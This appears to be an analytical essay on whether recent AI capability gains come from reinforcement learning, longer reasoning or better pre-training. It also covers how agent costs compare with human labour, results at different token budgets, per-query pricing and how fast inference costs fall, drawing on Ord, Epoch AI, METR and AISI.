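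Industry-wide trends don't separate the two gains either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models, but heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning arrived within a few months of one another. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation it offers is that recent RL had not focused on this kind of task. The test's tight limits could also have kept models from benefiting from more inference, so this exception doesn't separate the two causes.

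Differences in timing between companies may be more informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that the rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, large-scale RL had the same effect at both companies, but at different times. Anthropic had already released Sonnet 3.7, with its much longer thinking, in February 2025. If Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, longer thinking alone did not cause the change. The data are sparse, though, and others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research.

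Even a comparison at equal token counts can mislead if one model uses more computation per token. A model that uses twice as many weights per token as another needs about twice the computation to write the same answer. On Ord's MATH line, doubling the compute raises the score by nearly 6 points, which would cancel the whole RL boost. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, so such a difference is unlikely between the two models Ord compared. Comparisons between model generations or companies need to use cost or computation instead of tokens.

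### A third source of gains

Pre-training at OpenAI seems to have changed little for most of the period that Ord studied. The evidence is the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which OpenAI's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a text, so a lower number means better prediction. It is another name for pre-training loss and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the RL that comes afterwards.

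*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first and 17% a year later. The ratio between the two rates depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

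The flat period in pre-training loss makes the older comparisons easier to interpret. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Better pre-training can't explain much of that 22-point gap. Lorica credits much of it to RL, but o3 also writes far more than GPT-4o before it answers, and we can't separate the two effects using the loss figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Changes in pre-training therefore probably distort the comparison between o1 and o3 less than they might have.

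Comparisons between models from before and after the break in early 2026 are much harder to interpret. Pre-training improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so attributing the whole difference between them to RL and thinking would overstate the gains from both.

Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its sample of code was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be corrected for this. Even if the acceleration is real, it may be temporary. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. In that case the later slope reflects catching up and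 should not be extended far into the future.

Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index show no matching acceleration in early 2026. METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while pre-training loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have gained mainly from better token use in some years and from better pre-training in others, so the index could rise steadily while the causes changed. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

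*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, roughly estimates how much of open models' progress comes from everything outside pre-training. Ivanov measured how well the base models of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicted recent text. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a reasoning model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its own release date. With log-perplexity held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which reduces one concern about OpenAI's sample.

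Ivanov's 6.9 points include the effects of RL, longer thinking, distillation and anything else that improved with time, so his method can't separate them. It does show that a complete account needs at least three factors. Adding pre-training as the third increases the number of scores in the table from four to eight, and the Shapley value becomes an average over six orders instead of two.

### Is a percentage the right answer?

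Ord's order makes sense for questions about cost. A developer has to train a model before selling its thinking, and customers can then buy the trained model with a short or long thinking budget. Nobody sells a base model that writes 30 times its usual amount. Cutting Sonnet 3.7 from its longest setting to Sonnet 3.5's usual length saves a customer 97% of the tokens but lowers the MATH score by about 28 points. That 28-point drop doesn't depend on how the base model would have done with a longer budget, and Ord needs it for his argument that customers must keep paying for the gains.

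In the invented example, removing RL but keeping the long budget would lower the score by 26 points, so it does not follow that RL was worth only 6. Removing the long budget but keeping RL would lower it by 28. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 54 points, more than the 34 gained, because each includes the 20 points that need both RL and the long budget. A developer deciding whether RL was a good investment should use the 26-point figure or, better, compare the best result each model can achieve for the same money.

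A more basic objection is that public data can't determine how much of the gain comes from RL and how much from longer inference. This objection is strong for comparisons between generations, for the reasons above. It is weaker for Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, because outsiders can measure one of the models at several lengths and Ord's main conclusion holds despite moderate errors. But one pair of models from one company can't establish a general rule, and other models can behave quite differently, since Kim and colleagues found gains from RL without longer answers.

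Other researchers would say that the factors are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Pachocki writes that most other methods are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training. On that view, neither RL nor longer thinking makes a fixed contribution, because both depend on the quality of the base model. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues partly support this, since RL gained more from each tenfold increase in compute when pre-training had been longer.

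Ord also sees RL mainly as a way to make longer thinking useful, and objects to people who describe it as a cheap way to make a model smarter. He and his critics therefore disagree more about which costs to emphasise than about how RL works. A developer deciding what to do next needs to know how many points another million dollars of RL would add to its current model, and how many the same money would add if spent on longer thinking. Both figures have definite values even when there is no definite way to divide past gains between the two, so the decision doesn't depend on that division.

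### The experiment a developer could run

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the right kind of experiment on a different question, whether pre-training had improved since 2019 because of better data or better model designs. They took a published design and a published collection of text from each year and trained small models on combinations of the two, including pairs that had never been used together. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and a formula that added them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

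A developer could do the same with RL and thinking length. It would start from a base model whose training text contained no output from reasoning models, and save copies at several points in a long RL run. It would then give every copy, including the untrained base model, the same brief training to follow a stated token budget, as Aggarwal and Welleck did with L1. Without this step, scores at short budgets would reflect how much a model's performance drops when its reasoning is cut off. The developer would then test every copy at every budget on new problems, recording both the tokens and the computation used. Repeating the experiment with a stronger base model would add pre-training to the comparison.

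The tests themselves would be cheap. The developer could test five copies of each of two base models on 1,000 problems, with 16 attempts per problem at each of five budgets (500, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens). If every attempt used its full budget, the models would write about 27 billion tokens, costing about $270,000 at $10 per million. The second RL run would cost far more, but a developer that trains new models regularly may already have one. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily do the simpler version of this analysis.

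If the lines of score against tokens were parallel for all the copies, the split between RL and longer thinking would be the same whichever was added first, and a percentage would be meaningful. If the lines diverged as RL increased, the developer should publish the whole grid. A high figure like Patel and Han's 88% would not by itself show that the order is unimportant. In the invented MATH example, adding the separate effects of RL and length explains 85% of the variation among the four scores, yet the gain from longer thinking is 28 points in one order and 8 in the other.

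## More thinking per task versus longer tasks

When Ord compared Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 3.7, both models answered the same exam questions, so extra tokens always meant more thinking about the same problem. Comparisons are less simple for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer's command line. Agents now attempt much longer tasks than they did in 2024, and a longer task takes more tokens even if the model thinks no more about each part of it.

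### Cost as a fraction of human cost

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposed comparing what a model costs with what a person would have cost for the same task. The model's bill is then the product of two factors:

cost of the model's work = cost of a person doing the task × model's cost as a fraction of human cost

Suppose a software engineer costs $120 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $6, or 5% of the human cost. If its successor does a ten-hour task for $60, the total is ten times higher but still 5% of the human cost. If the successor needs $600, the fraction rises to 50%, and one more doubling would make the model as expensive as the engineer. Greenblatt counts only a rise in this fraction as inference scaling. Developers can gain from raising the fraction only until the model costs about as much as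 a person, but they could repeat the increase from $6 to $60 for as long as models keep managing longer tasks.

Greenblatt illustrates this with a chart of cost against time horizon, both on logarithmic axes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The human line is straight by definition, because a task twice as long costs twice as much in wages. He expects a model's curve to start out similarly linear, with each doubling of cost roughly doubling the time horizon. Beyond some length, the returns level off. Where answers are easy to check, for example, eight times the compute might still double the horizon, but the model's cost as a fraction of human cost would be four times as high.

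A new model can change this curve in two ways. It can extend the linear region, so that customers get longer tasks done at the same small fraction of human cost. Or it can perform much like its predecessor at low cost but keep improving as customers spend a larger fraction of human cost. Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind. His likely exception is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks depended partly on making good use of far more compute relative to human cost. His charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they aren't evidence of which kind of progress took place.

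### What agents cost per hour of human work

Two months earlier, Ord had tried to answer the question with real data in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He asked METR, which publishes the best-known time horizons, how much its tests had cost. METR explained that its total spending would mislead him, because it runs each model until performance stops improving and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at different costs per task.

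Ord divided the cost by the time horizon, measured in the hours a person would need, to get an hourly cost. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. The line that just touches a model's curve does so at the model's lowest hourly cost, a point Ord calls the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

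| | Cost per human hour | Fraction of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | 100% |
| Sonnet 3.5 at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 where its final plateau starts | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 on 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | 290% |

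By these figures, o3 would cost about $525 on a task that an engineer would do for $180, and would fail half the time. Models on the chart with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they were, METR's trend would partly reflect unsustainable spending, and practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind the trend.

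The evidence for a rising trend is thin. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. The two expensive models in the table are both from OpenAI, and METR estimated their prices from o1's. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower, and a later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Grok 4 also came out after o3 but had a sweet spot a hundred times cheaper. In the February 2026 discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord called his result only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

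### Ord's reply and the trouble with METR's curves

Replying to Greenblatt, Ord pointed out that the METR data don't show the linear region in the invented charts. The early part of each curve is steeper than a slope of 1, and he estimated by eye that some slopes are 5 or more. At a slope of 5, doubling the cost would multiply the time horizon by 32. He thought this strengthened the case for treating the early region separately from the later one, where returns are poor. But he had expected a model with more RL to outperform its predecessor at every cost, and the curves of OpenAI's models cross, except for o1-preview's, so which of the others is cheaper depends on the task length.

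Greenblatt answered that the curves don't show the best a model can do for a given amount of money. METR gave each model one large budget and worked out the scores for smaller budgets by cutting the runs off early. A model with a large budget may leave an essential step until late, as GPT-5 did, so a run cut off before that step counts as a failure. The model might have worked differently and succeeded if it had been told about the smaller budget. Ord accepted this. The problem makes the steep early slopes weak evidence against a linear region and his sweet spots less reliable.

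METR (2026) makes the same point more generally. Cutting one run short gives the same curve as a series of separately budgeted runs only if the agent's behaviour never depends on how much budget it expects to have left. METR compares this to a person planning differently for a day's work than for a week's. It recommends telling both people and agents their budget, but says nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

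Another problem is that Ord's hourly costs are probably too high, by different amounts for different models. Each is a spending limit divided by a time horizon, but most runs cost less than the limit, and the horizon depends partly on successes at tasks longer than the horizon. Suppose a model does one-hour tasks for $2 each and some four-hour tasks for $20 each. With a $20 limit, its time horizon might be two hours, which gives an hourly cost of $10, even though the model did the short tasks for $2 an hour and the long ones for $5 an hour.

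### Scores at different token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the effect of the token budget. *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports results on short cybersecurity tasks in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI used the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

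These budgets count everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. The accompanying technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes a software benchmark on which 250 steps used up to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. The researchers capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, so most of a large budget goes to keeping track of a long task rather than to longer chains of thought.

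AISI also compared token use with human working time on 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens from any model. Token use rose roughly in proportion to the time people need, which suggests that much of the increase comes from the work itself rather than from wasteful thinking. An exercise called The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Thirty million tokens is 1.5 million per human hour, not much more than the 1.25 million per hour that a budget of 2.5 million allows on a two-hour task.

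The proportion is less certain to hold for very long tasks. AISI gives an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't specify which quantity is raised to that power. If tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, a task 100 times longer needs only 25 times as many tokens, so longer tasks use fewer tokens per hour of human work. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7, the same task needs about 720 times as many. AISI's rough examples fit the second reading better: thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. If we assume a thousand, a million and a billion tokens and a 40-hour week, the tokens per human hour rise from 60,000 to 1 million to 25 million.

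A larger token budget helps more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The models could submit many answers to each task, and when a run outgrew the context window, a summary replaced the earlier text.

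| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

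Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain on TerminalBench was nearly as large as the gain on FrontierMath. It looks negligible only because the TerminalBench budget rose by little more than a third. The researchers used just 12 FrontierMath problems, and the results varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 when they didn't, so part of the larger gain came from this feedback.

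Extra budget can also be wasted. In earlier tests on difficult tasks, AISI found that cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again. It had expected this because extra tokens eventually prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets. AISI had previously estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month estimate also holds for that year, the doubling time at the larger limit is about three months. McFadyen and colleagues broke down the sources of the improvement task by task on six benchmarks. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, succeeded more consistently on five,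 and used fewer tokens per solved task on four.

### How this changes the split

Ord's result for Sonnet 3.7 still holds under Greenblatt's distinction because the problems stayed the same, so using 30 times as many tokens raised the model's cost relative to a person's by a factor of 30. But the model's cost started as a tiny fraction of the person's. The AIME gives students three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and 12 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour costs $24. If a short answer takes 1,000 tokens and a long one takes 30,000, at $10 per million tokens the model's cost rises from 1 cent to 30 cents, or from 0.04% to 1.25% of the engineer's. The long answer could use 80 times as many tokens before it cost as much as the engineer.

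The table divides the increase in spending on agents into longer tasks and a higher cost per human hour. It covers Ord's GPT-5 figures and the two AISI examples, using token limits in place of cost for the AISI examples.

| Comparison | Spending limit | Task length | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from 45-minute to 2-hour tasks | 25 times higher | 2.7 times longer | 9 times higher |
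| One recent model in AISI's tests | 20 times higher | 6 times longer | 3.3 times higher |
| The best models in AISI's tests | 20 times higher | 7 times longer | 2.9 times higher |

Longer tasks account for about 30% of the increase for GPT-5 and 60–65% in AISI's tests, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. AISI scored small budgets by cutting off longer runs, which probably makes the shorter horizons too short and exaggerates the growth in task length, so the share due to longer tasks may be too high. But only about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed 10 million tokens or more, so actual token use rose much less than the limit did, and using the limit makes that share too low.

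The same figures show that models gain less from more tokens than people do from more time. By the definition of the time horizon, a person given ten times as long can do a task ten times as long. At the rates in AISI's tests, a model given ten times the tokens can do tasks only four to four and a half times as long. METR likewise says that on most current tasks, agents do better than people when budgets are small and worse when they are large.

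All these comparisons give the same model a larger budget. Greenblatt's claim about 2025 concerns successive models, and the evidence on those mostly supports him. Time horizons on AISI's cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months even though the limit stayed at 2.5 million tokens, so each doubling halved the tokens available per hour of human work. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Older models may have stopped well short of the limit, in which case newer ones could have gained by using more of it. But raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%, so using more tokens can't explain most of the nearly sixfold improvement.

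The results also partly support Ord's concern. The trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so part of the recent progress appears only with a large token budget. Neither trend isolates the effect of RL, because better pre-training also raises scores at a fixed budget.

Human cost may not be the right ceiling either. In the thread with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West doubted that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If a finished project is worth more than the same hours spent on small jobs, customers could accept a rising cost per hour on longer tasks. A reader of the Redwood Research version of Greenblatt's post suggested testing the main dispute by checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. METR would need to compare the actual inference costs of successive models on tasks near their time horizons, after telling each model its budget.

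## What longer thinking costs per query

Developers charge by the token, so customers can work out the price of extra thinking. OpenAI publishes the formula for one request, and a customer who wants several attempts pays that amount for each:

cost = attempts × (new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price)

Input is everything the model reads, such as the question and any attached documents. Cached input is text that the developer's machines kept after processing it for an earlier request, and it costs much less. Output includes the chain of thought, and Google states in its price list that the output price covers thinking tokens. OpenAI notes that a higher effort setting doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens the model uses.

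### Prices at the end of 2026

The table's prices per million tokens come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The last two columns show the cost, at those prices, of a 1,000-token question with an answer of either 1,000 or 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Short answer | Long answer |
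|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 4.8 cents | $1.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 4.8 cents | $1.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 1.2 cents | 30 cents |

Making the output 30 times as long makes the query cost 25 times as much, because the cost of the question stays the same. Eight attempts at the long answer would cost $9.66 with either of the two more expensive models.

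In practice, customers choose an effort level rather than a number of tokens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the software developer Willison (2026) asked several OpenAI models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and recorded what each drawing cost.

| Model | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 18.4 cents | 33.9 cents | 63.2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 11.6 cents | 17.7 cents | 88.7 cents |
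| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | 2.4 cents | 6.7 cents | 13.7 cents |

Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from high to max made it cost nearly eight times as much. Each figure comes from a single drawing, so another attempt could cost quite a different amount.

Ord's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 allow a rough estimate of the cost of each extra correct answer. That model gained 28 points on MATH level 5 by using 30 times as many tokens. If a current model gained at the same rate as its answers grew from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens, 100 questions would cost $116 more at $40 per million tokens and bring 28 more correct answers, an average of about $4 each. Ord's straight line plots score against the logarithm of tokens, so the cost would rise from about 50 cents for the first extra correct answer to nearly $14 for the last. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, all these costs would be a quarter as large.

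The benefit of longer thinking relative to its cost varies too much across current models to express as a single rate. Claude Opus 5 scored no higher on ARC-AGI-1 at Max effort than at High, whereas ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 and cost less at its highest setting than at its lowest. Lowering the effort is not always a good way to save money. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as worthwhile only at high effort, less effective at medium and low, and very expensive at full effort.

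### Agents pay to reread their work

An agent's chain of thought may cost less than the text it reads. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model read 28.3 billion tokens during these tests, about 100 times the 275 million it wrote. The average task cost $26.54.

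At list prices, the output would have cost $11,000. If even 2.4% of the input was uncached, the input would have cost more than the output.

The ratio is so high because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, all written by the model, 100 steps cost about $13 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, including $8 for output. 400 steps cost about $102, but only $32 of that is for output. The amount reread grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the amount written grows in proportion to it.

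We therefore can't tell much about price from a token budget unless we know how many tokens of each type it includes. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the score by 11.7 points. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the extra 9 million tokens would cost $3.60 if they were all cached input and $360 if they were all output. Each additional solved problem would cost between $31 and $3,100.

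### Why more customers don't lower the bill

Ord's point that higher volume can't make up for a recurring cost applies to these prices. If a developer spreads $1 billion of training costs over 100 billion queries, training adds 1 cent to each query, while the thinking in the long answer costs $1.20 every time.

Ord infers that someone who stole the weights of such a model would save very little, because they would avoid the cent of training cost but still have to pay for the thinking. Free open-weight models would be less valuable to their users for the same reason. Ord also argues that long thinking would weaken a feedback loop that worries many people who expect rapid change. If the first human-level systems cost much less to run than people cost to employ, developers could put the profits into more chips, run more copies and earn still more. Each tenfold increase in thinking can make those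 copies up to ten times as expensive, which reduces or removes the profit.

The $1.20 is a list price and includes any margin the developer adds. Prices can also change for commercial reasons. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) reports that Google had scheduled the prices of its Gemini 4 Argon model to double on 1 December, from $2 and $10 per million tokens to $4 and $20. This increase is not evidence that the cost of running the model changed.

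### How fast the cost falls

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that customers pay for thinking each time they use a model, but doubted that this would stay expensive. It estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It also objected that Ord's study of agent costs included only models that were the best available at release, so the study could not show how much cheaper the same work later became.

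Epoch AI's main example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the cost about threefold, given the difference in token prices.

ScriptByAI, a site that collects model prices, lists o4-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, and AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2* lists the newer model at $14. At those prices, the output cost about $189 in April and $70 in December, falling by a factor of 2.7 in eight months. At that pace, the cost would fall by a factor of about 4.4 in a year, slightly below Epoch AI's range. Ord had forecast a fall by a factor of about four a year in his essay on log-x charts, so he and Epoch AI disagree less about the rate than about how much it matters.

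### Where the savings come from

The cost of solving a problem is a product:

cost = tokens written × computation per token × cost of each unit of computation

Epoch AI identifies several ways to lower the cost of a query. Developers can train models to reason more concisely, which reduces the number of tokens. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Smaller models need less computation per token, and distillation can make them more capable. Better serving methods also lower the cost. Sparse attention uses only part of the earlier text to compute each new token, and other methods compress the stored results of earlier computation. New chips reduce the cost of each calculation.

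Ord estimated that better chips alone cut costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If so, the other causes have to cut them by a further factor of roughly 3.6 to 7 a year to reach Epoch AI's range.

In the FrontierMath case, the saving came entirely from shorter output, which more than offset a higher price per token. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, while the price of each rose by a factor of 3.2. The higher price may well reflect a larger or more profitable model, but a customer would see only that it needed much less text. Coding agents have followed a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks, at 2.5 times the price per token, so it cost about the same and scored slightly better.

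Epoch AI mentions another possible source of savings. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so some tasks that used to need a long chain of thought may soon need a short one. This improvement does not seem to come from RL and may require larger models, which would offset part of the savings.

### Measurements since February

Costs fell quickly in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, against $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 5 points higher on the Intelligence Index. Much of the drop in cost came from halved token prices. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol, even though it wrote 10% to 30% more. OpenAI had halved the price of cached input and kept other prices the same, so cheaper cached input probably explains most of that difference.

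In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's September score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Cheaper tokens could account for the whole drop in cost, since Sol's input and output prices are a fifth of Astra's and its cached price is a tenth.

I would not extend that rate to a full year. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's most expensive product and Sol its economical one, so the comparison partly measures the gap between two product lines. Comparing models within one line is fairer. According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, for less than a third of the cost. Prices fell by 20% for new input and output and by 60% for cached input, too little to explain the saving, so the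 newer model must also have used fewer tokens.

The cost of the best available performance has not fallen as reliably. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of cached input by 75%. For Willison's drawings, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 37% less than its predecessor at high effort but 40% more at max effort, where it wrote about 75% more tokens.

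### How long a hundredfold increase lasts

If developers reach a new level of ability by making a model think 100 times as long, and the price of that ability then falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a query at that level would cost the original price again in two to three years.

| Yearly fall in cost | To cancel 10 times more thinking | 100 times more | 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
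| 4 times (Ord's forecast) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. After two years, the same work would cost $500 if costs fell at the fastest rate and $2,000 if they fell at the slowest.

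An ability that first required longer thinking later becomes available at the old price. Much of the saving comes from newer models that don't need the extra tokens, because they have been trained to do what an earlier model did by thinking longer. The return to the old price therefore doesn't mean that tokens will become 100 times cheaper.

The rate may not hold. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size are probably too small for general work as agents, however they are trained. Once models shrink to that size, further savings would have to come from shorter reasoning, better serving and better chips. If only chips kept improving, they would take nearly 14 years to offset a hundredfold increase, as the first row shows.

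Benchmarks may also overstate how much customers save. Epoch AI acknowledges that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and be more brittle elsewhere. Suppose a distilled model costs a tenth as much per attempt as the larger model and matches it on a benchmark, but succeeds half as often on a company's own tasks. The cost per success then falls by a factor of five, not ten, and the company also has to find and deal with the failures.

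Customers who always move to the newest model don't benefit from the falling price. A mathematician who wanted the best available help in December 2025 had little use for a model with the same FrontierMath score nine months later, when GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If thinking at the top setting grows fivefold a year while costs fall fivefold, that customer's bill doesn't change. Epoch AI is right about people whose needs stay the same, and Ord is right about those who need the best model available. A company whose competitors buy the best model may not be able to wait two years for a lower price.

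### Who can pay, and for what

Customers already pay very different prices. According to ScriptByAI, OpenAI charged $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, the version of o1 that used the most computation, and $60 for o1 itself. At GPT-6.2 Astra's current prices, someone who asked 20 long questions a day would spend about $725 a month. That would be a noticeable expense for most people, though perhaps not for a law firm.

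Many customers can get almost the same result for much less money. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Paying about five times as much for the extra half point makes sense only where a failure is expensive.

By the earlier estimate from MATH, thinking for up to 30,000 tokens is worth the cost if a correct answer is worth more than about $14. Ord expects the largest gains on problems that take people a long time or need methodical reasoning, and on those where someone can check the answer. Proofs and programs that must pass tests are good candidates, but restaurant recommendations aren't, because nobody can verify the answer however long the model thinks.

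Very expensive queries make the most sense when many people can use the answer. If $1 million of computation finds and fixes a flaw in software with 10 million users, the fix costs 10 cents per user. Ord is right that a developer can't spread the cost of thinking over separate questions, but the buyer of a reusable answer can spread it over everyone who benefits.

Longer thinking is also practical for people who need only a few answers and care little about the price. Ord suggests that policymakers and safety researchers could examine the first human-level systems while they are still too expensive for ordinary businesses. He warns that someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon wouldn't need to run a model at scale, and could make up for a weaker model by paying for more thinking.

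## How fast one chain of thought can be generated

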